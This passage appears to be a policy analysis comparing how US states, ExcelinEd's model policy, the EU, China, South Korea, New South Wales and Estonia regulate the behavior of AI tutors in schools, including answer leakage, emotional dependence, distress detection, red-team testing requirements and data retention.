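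Parents can also object to a tool's content through Florida's existing procedure for instructional materials. That procedure suits textbooks, where a parent can point to a page, but an AI tutor may never repeat the one reply a parent objects to.

Suppliers must keep conversations for at least 30 days, but a parent who first hears about a troubling exchange six weeks later may be unable to prove what was said because the supplier has deleted it. Districts may read the conversations before they are deleted, but the rule does not require them to.

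Each Florida district must publish a list of its approved tools and report to the state each tool's name, the grades and subjects it is used in, and how often and for how long students use it. Districts do not have to report anything about individual students or teachers. The education department will therefore learn from these reports how many hours students spend with AI tutors, but not what the tutors wrote.

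Districts must also review whether tools work, using evidence such as independent studies, but the lack of a study "may not, by itself, preclude approval." Without this exception, new products could hardly enter the market. However, it also allows a district to approve a tutor with no evidence that it works, and the district must then judge the tutor's effectiveness largely from its own experience.

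The rule also requires training for teachers and administrators. Andrew Spar, president of the Florida Education Association, the state's teachers' union, told Florida Phoenix that the union supports guidelines to protect children but does not want educators to get more work without more support.

### ExcelinEd's model: duties on the supplier

ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model policy for state legislatures published seven months before Florida's vote, assigns duties differently. Most fall on "operators," the companies that provide the tools. The only duty in its section on districts is to notify students and families in plain language. ExcelinEd is an education advocacy group that former Florida governor Jeb Bush founded, and its policy has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

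The model covers software that uses generative AI to teach students directly, but not tools that only teachers use. It defines a student as someone under 18, so a high school senior who turns 18 during the school year would lose its protection.

Its behavior clauses are closer to England's than Florida's are. An operator must have safeguards that guard against manipulative practices promoting compulsive use, limit "unnecessarily human-like behaviors" and prevent personal or emotional relationships with students. The tool's design must limit how far it completes assignments or generates answers for students. Teachers should be able to switch AI functions on or off for a particular assignment. The tool should also detect unsafe interactions, steer the student back to schoolwork and notify the teacher if violations continue.

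These clauses are weaker than they first appear because the section requires operators only to provide clear documentation describing such safeguards. A supplier whose tutor sometimes gives away answers could argue that it has complied because it has described a feature that limits this, and "limit" does not mean "prevent". ExcelinEd makes the section a minimum requirement for buying and continuing to use a tool, so a district could reject a supplier for poor documentation, but to reject one for its tutor's poor behavior, the district would probably have to show that the documentation was untrue.

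The model's rules on evidence are stricter. Operators of tools with a chatbot must keep auditable records of all student interactions and give access to authorized school staff and to parents who ask. ExcelinEd leaves the retention period blank for each state to fill in. Operators must also set measures for accuracy, bias and error rates, test their moderation systems regularly, and give districts a summary of the results each year. Before launching a tool, they must complete an "algorithmic impact assessment," a written evaluation of the tool's purpose, data, accuracy, fairness and human oversight, and update it annually.

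An operator that discovers a material safety or privacy incident must report it to the state and the affected district within 72 hours. A leak of student records would clearly count, and a tutor encouraging self-harm presumably would too. A tutor that had been giving out full solutions for months probably would not, because that is not a safety or privacy problem in the ordinary sense. The district might learn of it only from the annual summary, and only if the operator had chosen to measure it.

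Section 6, "Educational Efficacy," contains only a statement that it is intentionally blank. ExcelinEd gives no reason in the document. Perhaps it wanted states to write their own standard of evidence, or could not settle on one. A state that enacted the model as it stands would require suppliers to document hints, moderation and limits on human-like behavior, but not to show whether students learned anything.

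Under the model, the state education department must publish a list of tools it has reviewed, but the review has to cover only data and transparency, alignment with instruction, and accessibility. The state does not have to check the behavior that the model describes two sections earlier.

### The laws that states enacted in 2026

None of the new laws in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia, as FutureEd summarizes them, follows ExcelinEd's approach of setting behavior requirements for suppliers.

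Idaho's S 1227 requires the state education department to produce a framework covering privacy, purchasing, transparency, academic integrity, AI literacy and staff training. The governor signed it on March 19, 2026, and it took effect on July 1, according to the Idaho Legislature. The law doesn't require the framework to cover how an AI tutor talks to a student, but the department could address this under purchasing, for example by advising districts to buy only tutors that give hints first.

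Maryland's SB 720 requires the state to issue guidance and each district to adopt matching policies and appoint an AI coordinator. It sets up a statewide collaborative on AI in education and pays for teachers' training. It also supports certifying AI tools, which could eventually cover how the tools behave if certifiers decide to test that.

Oklahoma's SB 1734 goes further in regulating how AI is used. Districts' policies must list approved and prohibited uses in teaching, and an educator must direct the use of AI. AI may not be the primary basis for grades, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. These provisions restrict what adults do with the software's output, not what the software says to students. Parents in Oklahoma can opt their children out of student-facing tools without academic penalty, whereas parents in Florida must opt them in. If parents don't respond, their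 children can use the tutor in Oklahoma but not in Florida.

Virginia's HB 1186 creates a pilot program to fund and evaluate new uses of AI in schools. The state education department must publish guidance on safe, ethical and equitable use, and districts must adopt policies that match it.

Delegating the details is useful because AI tutors change quickly and a department can revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But as a result, these four laws contain almost nothing about how a supplier's product should respond to a student.

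### Utah's proposal

A law addressed to the tutor itself might look like Utah's SB 322. Senator John D. Johnson's bill, the Utah Legislature's *AI in Education Grant Amendments* (2026), is dated February 23, and FutureEd still described it as a proposal in June. It would create a "regulatory sandbox" in which schools volunteer to try AI systems under state supervision for up to three years at a time. Statewide use of a system would then require a vote of the legislature.

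Under the behavior clauses, a supplier's system "shall not" simulate romantic or personal relationships, create emotional dependency, or discourage a student from seeking help from parents, teachers or counselors. It may not diagnose or treat mental health conditions or act as a therapist. The supplier must also ensure that the system does not give complete answers to assignments "in a manner that undermines learning objectives." This rule is looser than England's sequence of hint, attempt and solution. It allows a full worked example where one would help, but it also leaves room for a supplier and a school to disagree about what the learning objective was.

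The bill requires the system to offer crisis contacts at once, including the state's SafeUT crisis line, when a student "explicitly" expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide or asks for mental health crisis support. This threshold is clear but high, and a message such as "im so dumb, no one will help me" would not meet it. A supplier could test for explicit statements far more easily than for the patterns England names, late-night use and reluctance to log off.

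Before a pilot starts, suppliers would have to red-team their systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The bill lists what testers should try, including requests for help with self-harm, attempts to get around filters, and requests to complete assignments or generate answers, so answer leakage would be tested alongside safety failures. Suppliers would report how often the system refused properly, and the state would publish the overall rates for each category. Suppliers would have to test again after a material change, when moving to new age groups, and at least once a year in longer pilots. They would have 48 hours to report a safety failure found during a pilot.

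Johnson's bill allows for problems that such tests miss. It states that suppliers need not make their systems invulnerable to all misuse, and it protects from liability under the testing section any supplier that tests in good faith and fixes problems reasonably. However, the program is voluntary, so a supplier with a badly behaved tutor could stay out.

The table sets the instruments side by side. For the four enacted laws it follows FutureEd's summaries.

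| Instrument | Legal status | Who must act | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 6A-1.0957 | Regulation, approved September 16, 2026; policies due by July 1, 2027 | District and charter school boards | Behavior, use and data, all through local policies |
| Florida, SB 482 and SB 2-D (school provisions) | Bills; failed in March and April 2026 | Schools and operators | Mostly notice to parents, opt-outs and access to accounts |
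| ExcelinEd model policy | Template from February 2026; no legal force | Mostly operators | Behavior, through documentation; data; records and incident reports |
| Idaho, S 1227 | Law, in force since July 1, 2026 | State department, then districts | Orders a framework and local policies |
| Maryland, SB 720 | Law, enacted 2026 | State department and districts | Orders guidance and local policies; supports certification |
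| Oklahoma, SB 1734 | Law, enacted 2026; policies due before the 2027–28 school year | Districts | Use, and orders local policies |
| Virginia, HB 1186 | Law, enacted 2026 | State department and districts | Funds pilots; orders guidance and local policies |
| Utah, SB 322 | Bill, introduced February 2026 | Suppliers and schools that volunteer | Behavior directly; also testing, use and data |

### What federal law adds

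Federal law adds rules about data but very few about how tutors behave. ExcelinEd lists three statutes that tools must comply with, including the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which gives parents the right to see their child's education records and limits whom a school may share them with. FERPA applies to schools that receive federal education money, so it binds a supplier mainly through its contract with the school. Florida's rule cites FERPA as the reason for keeping conversations for 30 days, which suggests the state believes parents may be entitled to read their child's chats with a tutor.

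The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act binds companies directly, generally requiring a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that get certain federal discounts on internet access to filter obscene and harmful images and to have an internet safety policy. An AI tutor could flatter a student, pose as a friend and do all the student's homework without breaking any of these provisions, as long as it handled the data properly.

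The federal government has otherwise mostly promoted AI in schools. FutureEd notes that President Trump issued an executive order on AI literacy and classroom integration early in his second term, and that the US Department of Education made AI in education a priority for grants. A grant priority can influence what districts buy, but neither measure, as FutureEd describes it, sets rules for how an AI tutor should behave. Perez argued that AI policy should be federal, but that left Florida's schools with little to rely on in the meantime.

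### How a duty on a school reaches a supplier

The effect of Florida's rule on a supplier depends on the district. A large district can insist on a clause against simulated friendship and ask for sample conversations, while a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, even though it has the same duty under the rule. Florida has 67 county districts, and charter school boards must also adopt policies, so a supplier could face dozens of interpretations of "viewpoint neutral". It might respond by building its product to satisfy the strictest large customer, or by sending every customer the same written assurances.

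The arrangement is weakest after the contract is signed. For example, a Florida district could approve a math tutor in August 2027 after checking that it is businesslike and doesn't try to befriend students. In October, the supplier could switch to a newer, warmer model that greets students with "I missed you!" and asks them to stay for one more problem. The supplier would not have asked for this behavior and might not notice it.

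Florida's rule leaves the district with a problem, but perhaps not the supplier. The district will find out if a parent complains or if somebody reads the conversations before they expire. It can then remove the tutor from its list, but it can demand a correction only if the contract gives it that right. Under ExcelinEd's model, the supplier would have records of every greeting, though it could reasonably doubt that "I missed you!" was a safety incident to report within 72 hours. Utah's bill would probably treat the tutor's new model as a material change, so the supplier would have to test the tutor again. The bill's ban on simulating personal relationships would apply whatever the supplier had intended.

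## What have other countries required?

American states mostly regulate AI tutors through schools. The European Union regulates the software directly, and China's education ministry limits what students may do with it at each age. South Korea certified products before schools used them, but later reversed that policy. New South Wales, in Australia, built its own tutor, while Estonia adapted one with OpenAI's help.

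### European Union: a ban and a risk category

The EU's AI Act binds suppliers in every member state and has two provisions aimed at education. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Annex III classifies certain educational uses as high-risk, but the duties for that category do not apply yet.

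The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or bodily behavior, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which explain the ban but are not binding, count typing rhythm as biometric but not the content of what somebody writes. So a tutor breaks the ban if it watches a student through a webcam and changes the subject when the student looks bored, but not if it reads "i hate this, im so dumb" and concludes that the student is upset. Most of the monitoring for distress that England expects would therefore be legal in the EU. A tutor with a voice mode may respond to what a student says, but it may not infer from a shaky voice that the student is upset.

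The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly, and general monitoring of well-being does not count as medical. A supplier that wanted to detect suicidal students by voice might qualify for the safety exception, but it would have to explain why the students' words were not enough. Under the guidelines, an app that detects emotions while teaching Spanish breaks the ban if a school requires students to use it, but not if a teenager chooses to use it at home.

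Annex III has four educational entries: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The second matters most for tutors because it expressly includes using the outcomes to steer a student's learning. A tutor that explains photosynthesis on request is probably outside this category, but one that also grades the student's answers and uses the grades to decide whether the student repeats the unit is inside it. Many tutors fall in between, since a tutor that chooses its next hint based on the student's last mistake is making frequent small evaluations.

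The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only do a narrow or preparatory task, but it never exempts one that profiles people. A tutor that tracks each student's weaknesses may well be profiling students. A tutor that reports on individual students, as England expects, is therefore more likely to count as high-risk in the EU.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They adopted the final text on June 29 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The amendments took effect on July 27, and the duties for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Omnibus also added bans to Article 5 that apply from December 2, 2026, but they change little for tutoring because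 they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

From December 2027, the Act will require the supplier of a high-risk tutor to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. None of these duties requires a tutor to withhold an answer. Two provisions that are not specific to schools come closer to regulating how a tutor behaves. Since August 2, 2026, a chatbot has had to make clear that it is AI unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans manipulation, including exploiting a child's age, where it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Telling a student that a mediocre essay is brilliant would rarely meet that test.

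EU member states can add rules for their own schools. Greek ministers did so in May 2026 with a joint decision on AI in secondary education, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI report posted on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR. Schools take part voluntarily, and trained teachers supervise. The decision bans fully automated grading and the profiling of students. If "profiling" means the same as in EU law, the Greek ban could rule out a tutor that the AI Act would only classify as high-risk.

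### China: limits by age

China's education ministry published two documents in May 2025, one on teaching students about AI and one on using generative AI in schools. The second, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), is guidance from the ministry's steering committee on basic education and sets no penalties. It becomes more permissive as students get older:

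- **Primary school:** students may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it as a classroom aid.
- **Middle school (grades 7–9):** students may analyze the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent."
- **High school (grades 10–12):** students may do exploratory learning that draws on how the technology works.

The limit for primary schools is a rule on use, but whether it applies depends on what the software does. A program that picks spelling exercises from a prepared list seems to be allowed. An AI tutor composes its replies, so it probably counts as open-ended, in which case a nine-year-old could use one only with an adult. The guide doesn't define "open-ended," so schools have to decide whether the term covers products such as a chatbot that discusses only one textbook.

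The Chinese ministry takes nearly the opposite view from Florida and England on emotional matters. It suggests that students, guided and supervised by teachers and parents, confide in an AI assistant about distress such as anxiety over learning and receive "emotional comfort and positive coping suggestions." It also recommends AI "study partners" and, for younger students, picture books whose virtual characters talk with the child. Florida's rule would bar a district from deploying a tool designed to give such comfort, even with a teacher supervising. The Chinese approach relies on that supervision, which may be hard to provide because students often confide in software to avoid telling an adult.

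The ministry is also concerned about students letting software think for them, but it makes students and teachers responsible for preventing this. Students should avoid simply copying generated content into homework, and teachers may not use AI as a substitute for teaching or to answer students' questions directly. The ministry does not ask suppliers in the guide to make their tutors give hints before solutions. It addresses suppliers only in the last section, where it asks them, along with social organizations and research institutions, to provide suitable products, manage data security, and avoid applying technology to inappropriate situations.

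The ban on using AI to answer students' questions also seems to conflict with the ministry's suggestion to use AI-powered "digital teachers" to answer questions in regions that are short of teachers. Perhaps the ministry objects to AI answering questions only when it replaces a teacher who is available.

Local education departments have the most direct influence on suppliers. The ministry tells them to keep an up-to-date "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. A department could make hint-first tutoring a condition of listing, but the guide does not suggest this or any other test of how a tool behaves.

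China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, also published draft rules for comment in December 2025 on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with its users. The draft would require providers to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. It probably wouldn't cover a tutor that only teaches algebra, but it might well cover the assistant that the education ministry imagines, which comforts anxious students.

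### South Korea: certified, then demoted

South Korea tried certification on a national scale. Private publishers made AI digital textbooks that diagnosed a student's level, adapted the exercises and showed the teacher the results. Some also had a chatbot. The government treated these products as textbooks, so each one had to pass a state review before any school could use it. By the end of November 2024, 76 had passed.

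In the review, curriculum bodies checked the content for errors and for fit with the national curriculum, and a state agency for education technology checked the software. Publishers had to follow development guidelines that also covered the privacy and security of children's data, in line with the country's data protection law, according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). A review like this works well for lessons and exercises that stay the same after approval, but it is much less informative about a chatbot.

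Before the program started, the ministry responded to criticism by dropping its plans for Korean and home economics and delaying social studies and science until 2027. On December 26, 2024, the National Assembly passed a bill to classify the products as "educational materials," which schools would not have to adopt (The Asia Business Daily, *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed*). The acting president vetoed it in January. Weeks before the school year, publishers and the government still had not agreed on subscription fees, and regional education offices were following different policies.

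Students in a few grades began using the textbooks in March 2025 for English, math and computing. Only between 30 and 40 percent of schools adopted them in the first half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed*. Opponents argued that nobody had shown the textbooks helped students learn, and objected to the cost, the extra screen time and the collection of children's data.

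South Korea's AI textbooks had been the flagship education reform of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who was removed from office in April 2025. AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* reports that on August 4 the Democratic Party, by then in power, passed a new amendment without support from other parties. The amendment limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and expressly excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology," according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025).

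Schools can still use the textbooks as supplementary material, but the amendment removed the legal and financial basis for the national program. Publishers had invested about 800 billion won and after one semester did not know whether they would recover the money (Financial News, 2025). They complained that lawmakers were scrapping the policy "without proper verification." One semester is indeed too short to show much about learning, but the ministry had also introduced the textbooks without such evidence.

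The amendment applied to the whole category, so even a product that behaved faultlessly lost its status. This is a discouraging precedent for suppliers deciding whether to spend money on meeting a government standard. Certification had shown that a product met the ministry's criteria, but many parents, teachers and legislators had never agreed with those criteria.

### Australia: the state as supplier

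Australia has national guidance, but its states run the public schools. The education ministers approved the Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools in October 2023. It has six principles, covering teaching and learning, well-being, transparency, fairness, accountability, and privacy and safety, and it is not law. One of its statements is that schools should use generative AI in ways that support critical thinking and creativity rather than restrict human thought. This describes what a school should achieve and leaves open what a tutor should write when a student asks for the answer. (A separate national scheme assesses commercial products for schools.)

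New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, built its own AI tutor, NSWEduChat, which its education department owns. Students can use it only in a "student mode," which offers guidance and asks open-ended questions instead of just giving direct answers, according to the NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat*. Staff can switch between student mode and their own, so teachers can see how the tool will respond to students before using it in a lesson.

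The New South Wales education department began a trial of its AI tool in 16 schools in early 2024, expanded it to 50 schools and then opened the tool to all staff. Public school students in Years 5 to 12, roughly ages 10 to 18, got access in October 2025. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* reported that South Australia was extending its own tool, EdChat, to all public high schools at the same time, after a trial with 10,000 students.

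In Australia, the student mode of NSWEduChat filters profanity and harmful content, limits topics, and cannot make pictures, video or music. The NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* asks parents to have their children use the tool only for schoolwork and take anything else to a trusted adult. The department also restricts students' use of other generative AI on its networks, and enables a tool only after assessing its safety, security and value for teaching.

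Because the New South Wales education department owns its AI tutor, NSWEduChat, it can enforce rules about the tutor's behavior more directly than authorities that rely on vendors. If teachers report that the tool gives away too much, the department can rewrite the system prompt itself without having to prove that anybody broke a contract. It still depends on model developers, because NSWEduChat uses a blend of large language models (Everingham, in *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students*).

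Under this arrangement, the department also judges its own product. It describes student mode as "rigorously tested" in the 50 trial schools and cites favorable feedback from principals as evidence. That feedback has some value, but it doesn't show how often the tool gives away answers or whether students learn more.

The instruction "No direct answers" is fairly clear for algebra but vague for a story, where it can be hard to say what counts as withholding. In a video on the department's site, a mother says her Year 5 daughter used the tool to turn a couple of sentences about the family's mango tree into a long story, and the girl says she used to be weak at writing. Her principal adds that students ask the tool to rephrase what they have written and then judge the result critically. A tool that rephrases a child's sentences is doing some of the child's writing, though this may be good teaching.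 EducationHQ's *Tailored tech* reports that students in the trial most often wanted feedback on their writing.

### Estonia: behavior by negotiation

Estonia announced its AI Leap program in February 2025. Surveys had found that 64% to 90% of students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and the government thought a ban would not be credible, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. A foundation set up by the state and private donors runs the program. The budget for the pilot year was €4 million, half of it from the education ministry.

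Estonia's government required OpenAI and Google to agree in writing not to train their models on students' data and to store the data in agreed data centers, The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports. The ministry also talked to the French company Mistral, whose product was not yet what it wanted. The government presumably got these terms partly because it had several possible partners and partly because OpenAI wanted to sell to other governments, to which it now presents Estonia as an example.

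OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu together adapted ChatGPT into a tutoring app for upper secondary students and designed how it behaves. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time. It gives short replies, which are in Estonian except in language lessons.

Educational psychologists in Estonia wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave, and the program tests it against them continuously and adjusts it where it falls short. Under the criteria, the app should do such things as:

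- help the student make a plan
- prompt students to catch their own mistakes
- ask for an explanation of their reasoning
- reassure them that confusion is part of learning
- suggest ways to practice in a new setting

Most of these describe what a tutor should do, while the English and Florida texts mostly list what it should not. The program also required the app to recognize warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services. The agreements described by The Innovator concern data, and it is less clear whether OpenAI would breach any obligation if a later model did worse on the 19 criteria.

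Legal questions remained after the negotiations with the companies. ERR News reported in *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that the government postponed student access, planned for September 2025, because rules on protecting minors' data were not ready. Schools also had no legal basis for using AI apps in formal teaching until parliament amended the law in December 2025. Students got the app in late January 2026, and the program is now expanding into vocational schools.

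By March 2026, 7,700 of about 20,000 eligible Estonian students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five eligible students. The minister put usage at about half of the students in May. In a survey at the end of the first year, the app scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction and −27.5 as a net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it (PyTorchKR). Only 182 students answered, and it's unclear from the scores whether they disliked being asked questions instead of getting answers or disliked something else, such as slow replies. About 900 students who had tried the app the previous fall reportedly liked being asked questions. But Estonian teachers leave much of the choice to students, and those who find the app tiresome can use ChatGPT on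 the same phone.

The foundation also paid for an independent risk analysis, which the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics carried out from January to June 2026. AI Leap lists 12 risks from the analysis, three of which bear directly on negotiated behavior. An app under an outside company's control may convey values that conflict with Estonia's own. Heavy use may lead students to treat AI as a person and withdraw from people. Schools may also have too little control over the app to meet their legal obligations for it. The analysts cautioned that a domestic alternative, built with Estonia's own expertise and infrastructure, might be worse and less secure.

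Nobody has published results on learning yet. The University of Tartu is running a randomized controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that combines students' chat logs with standardized tests, and its findings were due by the end of 2026. In a November report, OpenAI advised governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, and warned that activated accounts and satisfaction scores are not evidence of learning. This is good advice, though OpenAI is a partner in the trial of its own product.

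### Five methods

| Method | Case | Status in December 2026 | Who decides how the tutor responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | EU, inferring emotions from biometric data | Law, applied since February 2, 2025 | Supplier, within the ban |
| Prohibit | China, independent open-ended use in primary school | Guidance from May 2025 | Supplier, if it wants a place on a local whitelist |
| Classify by risk | EU, evaluating learning outcomes | Law; duties apply from December 2, 2027 | Supplier, which must manage and document the risks |
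| Certify | South Korea, AI digital textbooks | Textbook status abolished in August 2025 | Publisher, within state guidelines |
| Build | New South Wales, NSWEduChat | In use as a department service | The department |
| Negotiate | Estonia, AI Leap | In use, with a legal basis since December 2025 | The foundation and its researchers, with OpenAI |

Prohibition works best for features an inspector can see, such as a webcam that reads faces. It works poorly for answer leakage, where the tutor gives away the answer, because doing so is sometimes right and a legislature would have to specify when. Risk classification avoids this problem by regulating the supplier's process, but a careful supplier can then comply even if its theory of teaching is poor.

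Only New South Wales and Estonia have got an AI tutor to coach students before it answers, and neither did so by making coaching a legal duty. New South Wales owns its tutor, and Estonia was a customer that OpenAI wanted. Both can correct the tutor within days if it starts revealing too much of the answer. A small school district that buys a finished product has neither advantage, and neither does a regulator in another field unless its government is also a large buyer of the systems it regulates.

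## Can good tutoring be written down as a rule?

New South Wales and Estonia can adjust their tutors whenever the replies are poor, so neither has to define good tutoring completely in advance. An authority that regulates somebody else's tutor has to write down what it wants, and the supplier, the school and perhaps one day a court then have to interpret what it wrote.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes in advance what people may do, and a standard, which leaves much of that judgment until after they have acted. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "unreasonable speed" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what it forbids until a judge considers a particular driver on a particular road.

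In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to create than standards. Standards usually take more work to use, since people have to interpret them when they decide how to act and an adjudicator has to interpret them again afterward. People are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content is decided later, if they can easily find out what the rule means for them. But rules can prohibit harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct.

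Kaplow separates this question of timing from that of detail. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he says that a law can distinguish more or less finely between kinds of behavior, no matter when the distinctions are made. "No AI tutor may call itself 'I'" would be a simple rule. England's version is more complex because it makes an exception for role-play, and the exception contains a small standard, since the role-play must be "pedagogically-justified." England's ministry named the whole document "standards," but many of its clauses are rules in the legal sense.

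Rules look attractive for the most common situations in AI tutoring, at least for the work they save. Students constantly type some version of "just tell me", and it takes less work for one ministry to decide what should happen next than for every supplier and school to decide separately. Other situations are rare and varied. A student might mention something worrying about a relative halfway through an essay on *Macbeth*, and nobody could list every form this might take.

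A standard also needs someone to decide what it means. Judges have spent decades working out what phrases like "reasonable speed" require, but England's document is guidance, so nobody has the job of ruling on its vaguer phrases. In Florida, each school board interprets the state's wording for itself.

### What an examiner would have to decide

The clauses in this table come from England's guidance, Florida's regulation and ExcelinEd's model policy. They differ mainly in how much an examiner would need to see.

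| Evidence needed | Clause | What the examiner must decide |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | England: avoid I-statements such as "I think" | Whether the tutor is referring to itself, and whether it is playing a permitted role |
| One reply | England: no pressure to conform, such as "Your peers have already completed this task" | Whether a differently worded sentence applies the same pressure |
| One reply | England: no "absolute, or unjustified confidence" | How sure the tutor had reason to be |
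| One reply | Florida: tools must be "accurate" | Whether the reply is correct, and how many wrong ones are too many |
| Whole conversation | England: a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt" | Whether the student tried, or typed something just to get the answer |
| Whole conversation | England: hints first, then "gradually" more detail | Whether any reply revealed too much too soon |
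| Whole conversation | ExcelinEd: notify teachers of "repeated violations" | What a violation is, and how many make it repeated |
| Purpose or long-term effect | Florida: no anthropomorphic features "for the purpose of" keeping a student interacting | Why the supplier included the feature |
| Purpose or long-term effect | ExcelinEd: limit "unnecessarily human-like behaviors" | What the behavior would be necessary for |
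| Purpose or long-term effect | England: mitigate the potential for "emotional dependence" | Whether the student depends on the tutor, and whether the tutor's design encouraged it |
| Purpose or long-term effect | England: mitigate "long-term developmental harm" | How the student would have developed without the tutor |

Even the clauses that can be checked from a single reply are harder to check automatically than they look. A program that searched for "I think" would flag a tutor for correcting a student's sentence "I think Hamlet are mad." It would pass the greeting "Your study buddy missed you yesterday!", which doesn't contain the word "I". An examiner has to read that greeting to notice that other clauses in the English document cover it.

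"Genuine learner attempt" is probably the most important phrase in the table and one of the hardest to define precisely. The ministry could count any message containing a number, but then a student could type 999 and get the solution. It could require one correct step, but that would exclude a student who made an honest mistake in the first line, or one who writes "i dont get what x is," which may be the most useful thing that student could tell a teacher. It could require three minutes on the problem, which is easy to check in a log, but a student could wait three minutes without trying. An examiner could test any of these rules, but each would give the wrong result for some students.

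A human tutor uses judgment to decide what counts as a genuine attempt, and a language model can try to do the same. A supplier can copy "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt" into the system prompt and leave the model to apply it in each conversation. This makes a vague clause much easier to follow than if a lawyer had to interpret it every time. But two models may classify the same message differently, and an examiner who disagrees with both has no definition to cite.

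Reading a tutor's conversations isn't enough to tell whether it complies with the clauses on purpose and long-term effect. A student who logs on every night in May might be emotionally dependent on the tutor or might be studying for exams in June. To show developmental harm, researchers would have to compare students who used the tutor with similar students who didn't, probably over years, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model several times.

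This complicates England's proposed certification scheme, under which, Tes reported, companies would have to design products to minimize the risk of such harm. If officials certify a product before schools use it, they would have to judge its design without seeing its effects. They might use the "child-development impact plan" that current guidance asks suppliers to publish, but a supplier could write a good plan for a poor tutor.

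### Requirements that conflict

Some of the contradictions in these texts are drafting mistakes. England's guidance bars a product from threatening the "withholding of benefits" if a student fails to do something, but also calls for it to withhold the full solution until the student has tried. Under a literal reading, a tutor that displays "The solution will stay hidden until you try the first step" follows the second rule but breaks the first. The ministry almost certainly didn't intend this, and a short exemption for solutions would fix it.

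**Distress and emotional needs.** England expects AI tutors to detect signs of distress, while Florida bars districts from deploying AI designed to meet a student's social or emotional needs. A supplier can probably satisfy both by keeping the detector separate from the tutor. Florida's clause on undisclosed monitoring covers only AI instructional tools, and the Florida Department of Education's definition of those tools excludes systems that do not interact with students. A separate program that scanned transcripts and alerted a counselor would therefore probably fall outside that clause. The ban on meeting emotional needs covers "any form of artificial intelligence," but it would be hard to argue that a program meets those needs if it never writes to the student. Adding a sentence to Florida's rules to say that a tool may recognize distress and refer the student to an adult would also protect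 detectors built into the tutor.

A rule about how kind the tutor's own reply may be is harder to draft. Suppose a student writes "my dog died so i didnt do the reading." A tutor that answers "Please summarize chapter 3" complies with Florida's rule, but most teachers would be appalled by it. "That's hard. Is there someone at home you can talk to?" is much better, though it does briefly meet an emotional need. Florida could allow brief sympathy, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as brief.

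ExcelinEd's model has a more dangerous but easily fixed flaw. Its moderation clause sets the same procedure for a student who mentions suicide as for one who swears at the software. Read literally, the clause would have the tool steer the first student back to the lesson and require it to tell a teacher only if the student mentioned suicide again. A state that adopts the model should write separate procedures for misconduct and for students in danger.

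Software can detect that a student is becoming dependent on a tutor only by tracking that student over time. The Department for Education expects products to do this and to log every conversation, while storing only the minimum data necessary. These requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because the monitoring determines how much data is necessary. But since that includes everything a student types, the minimum-data requirement does little to limit what is stored.

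ExcelinEd's model seems to contradict itself. It allows a tool to process only the data necessary for its "intended instructional function," but also requires the operator to keep records of all student interactions, which are not needed to teach algebra. Adding safety and auditing to the permitted purposes would fix this.

England could reduce its own conflict by having suppliers keep counts instead of conversations. The software might record that a student logged on after midnight nine times in a month, then delete what the student wrote. Under one of the ministry's existing clauses, teachers similarly learn what kind of personal information a student shares "without directly disclosing the content." But a safeguarding lead who receives an alert needs the text to tell whether the student is in trouble or writing an essay about depression.

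Telling students about the monitoring also has a drawback, because a student who knows that the tutor reports to adults may stop telling it anything worrying. England's guidance cites a children's privacy code under which services should tell children clearly when they monitor them, and Florida forbids undisclosed monitoring. These are good requirements, but better wording cannot remove the trade-off. The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools at least distinguishes clearly between a student's face or voice and the student's words, but it does not settle how long a supplier should keep the words.

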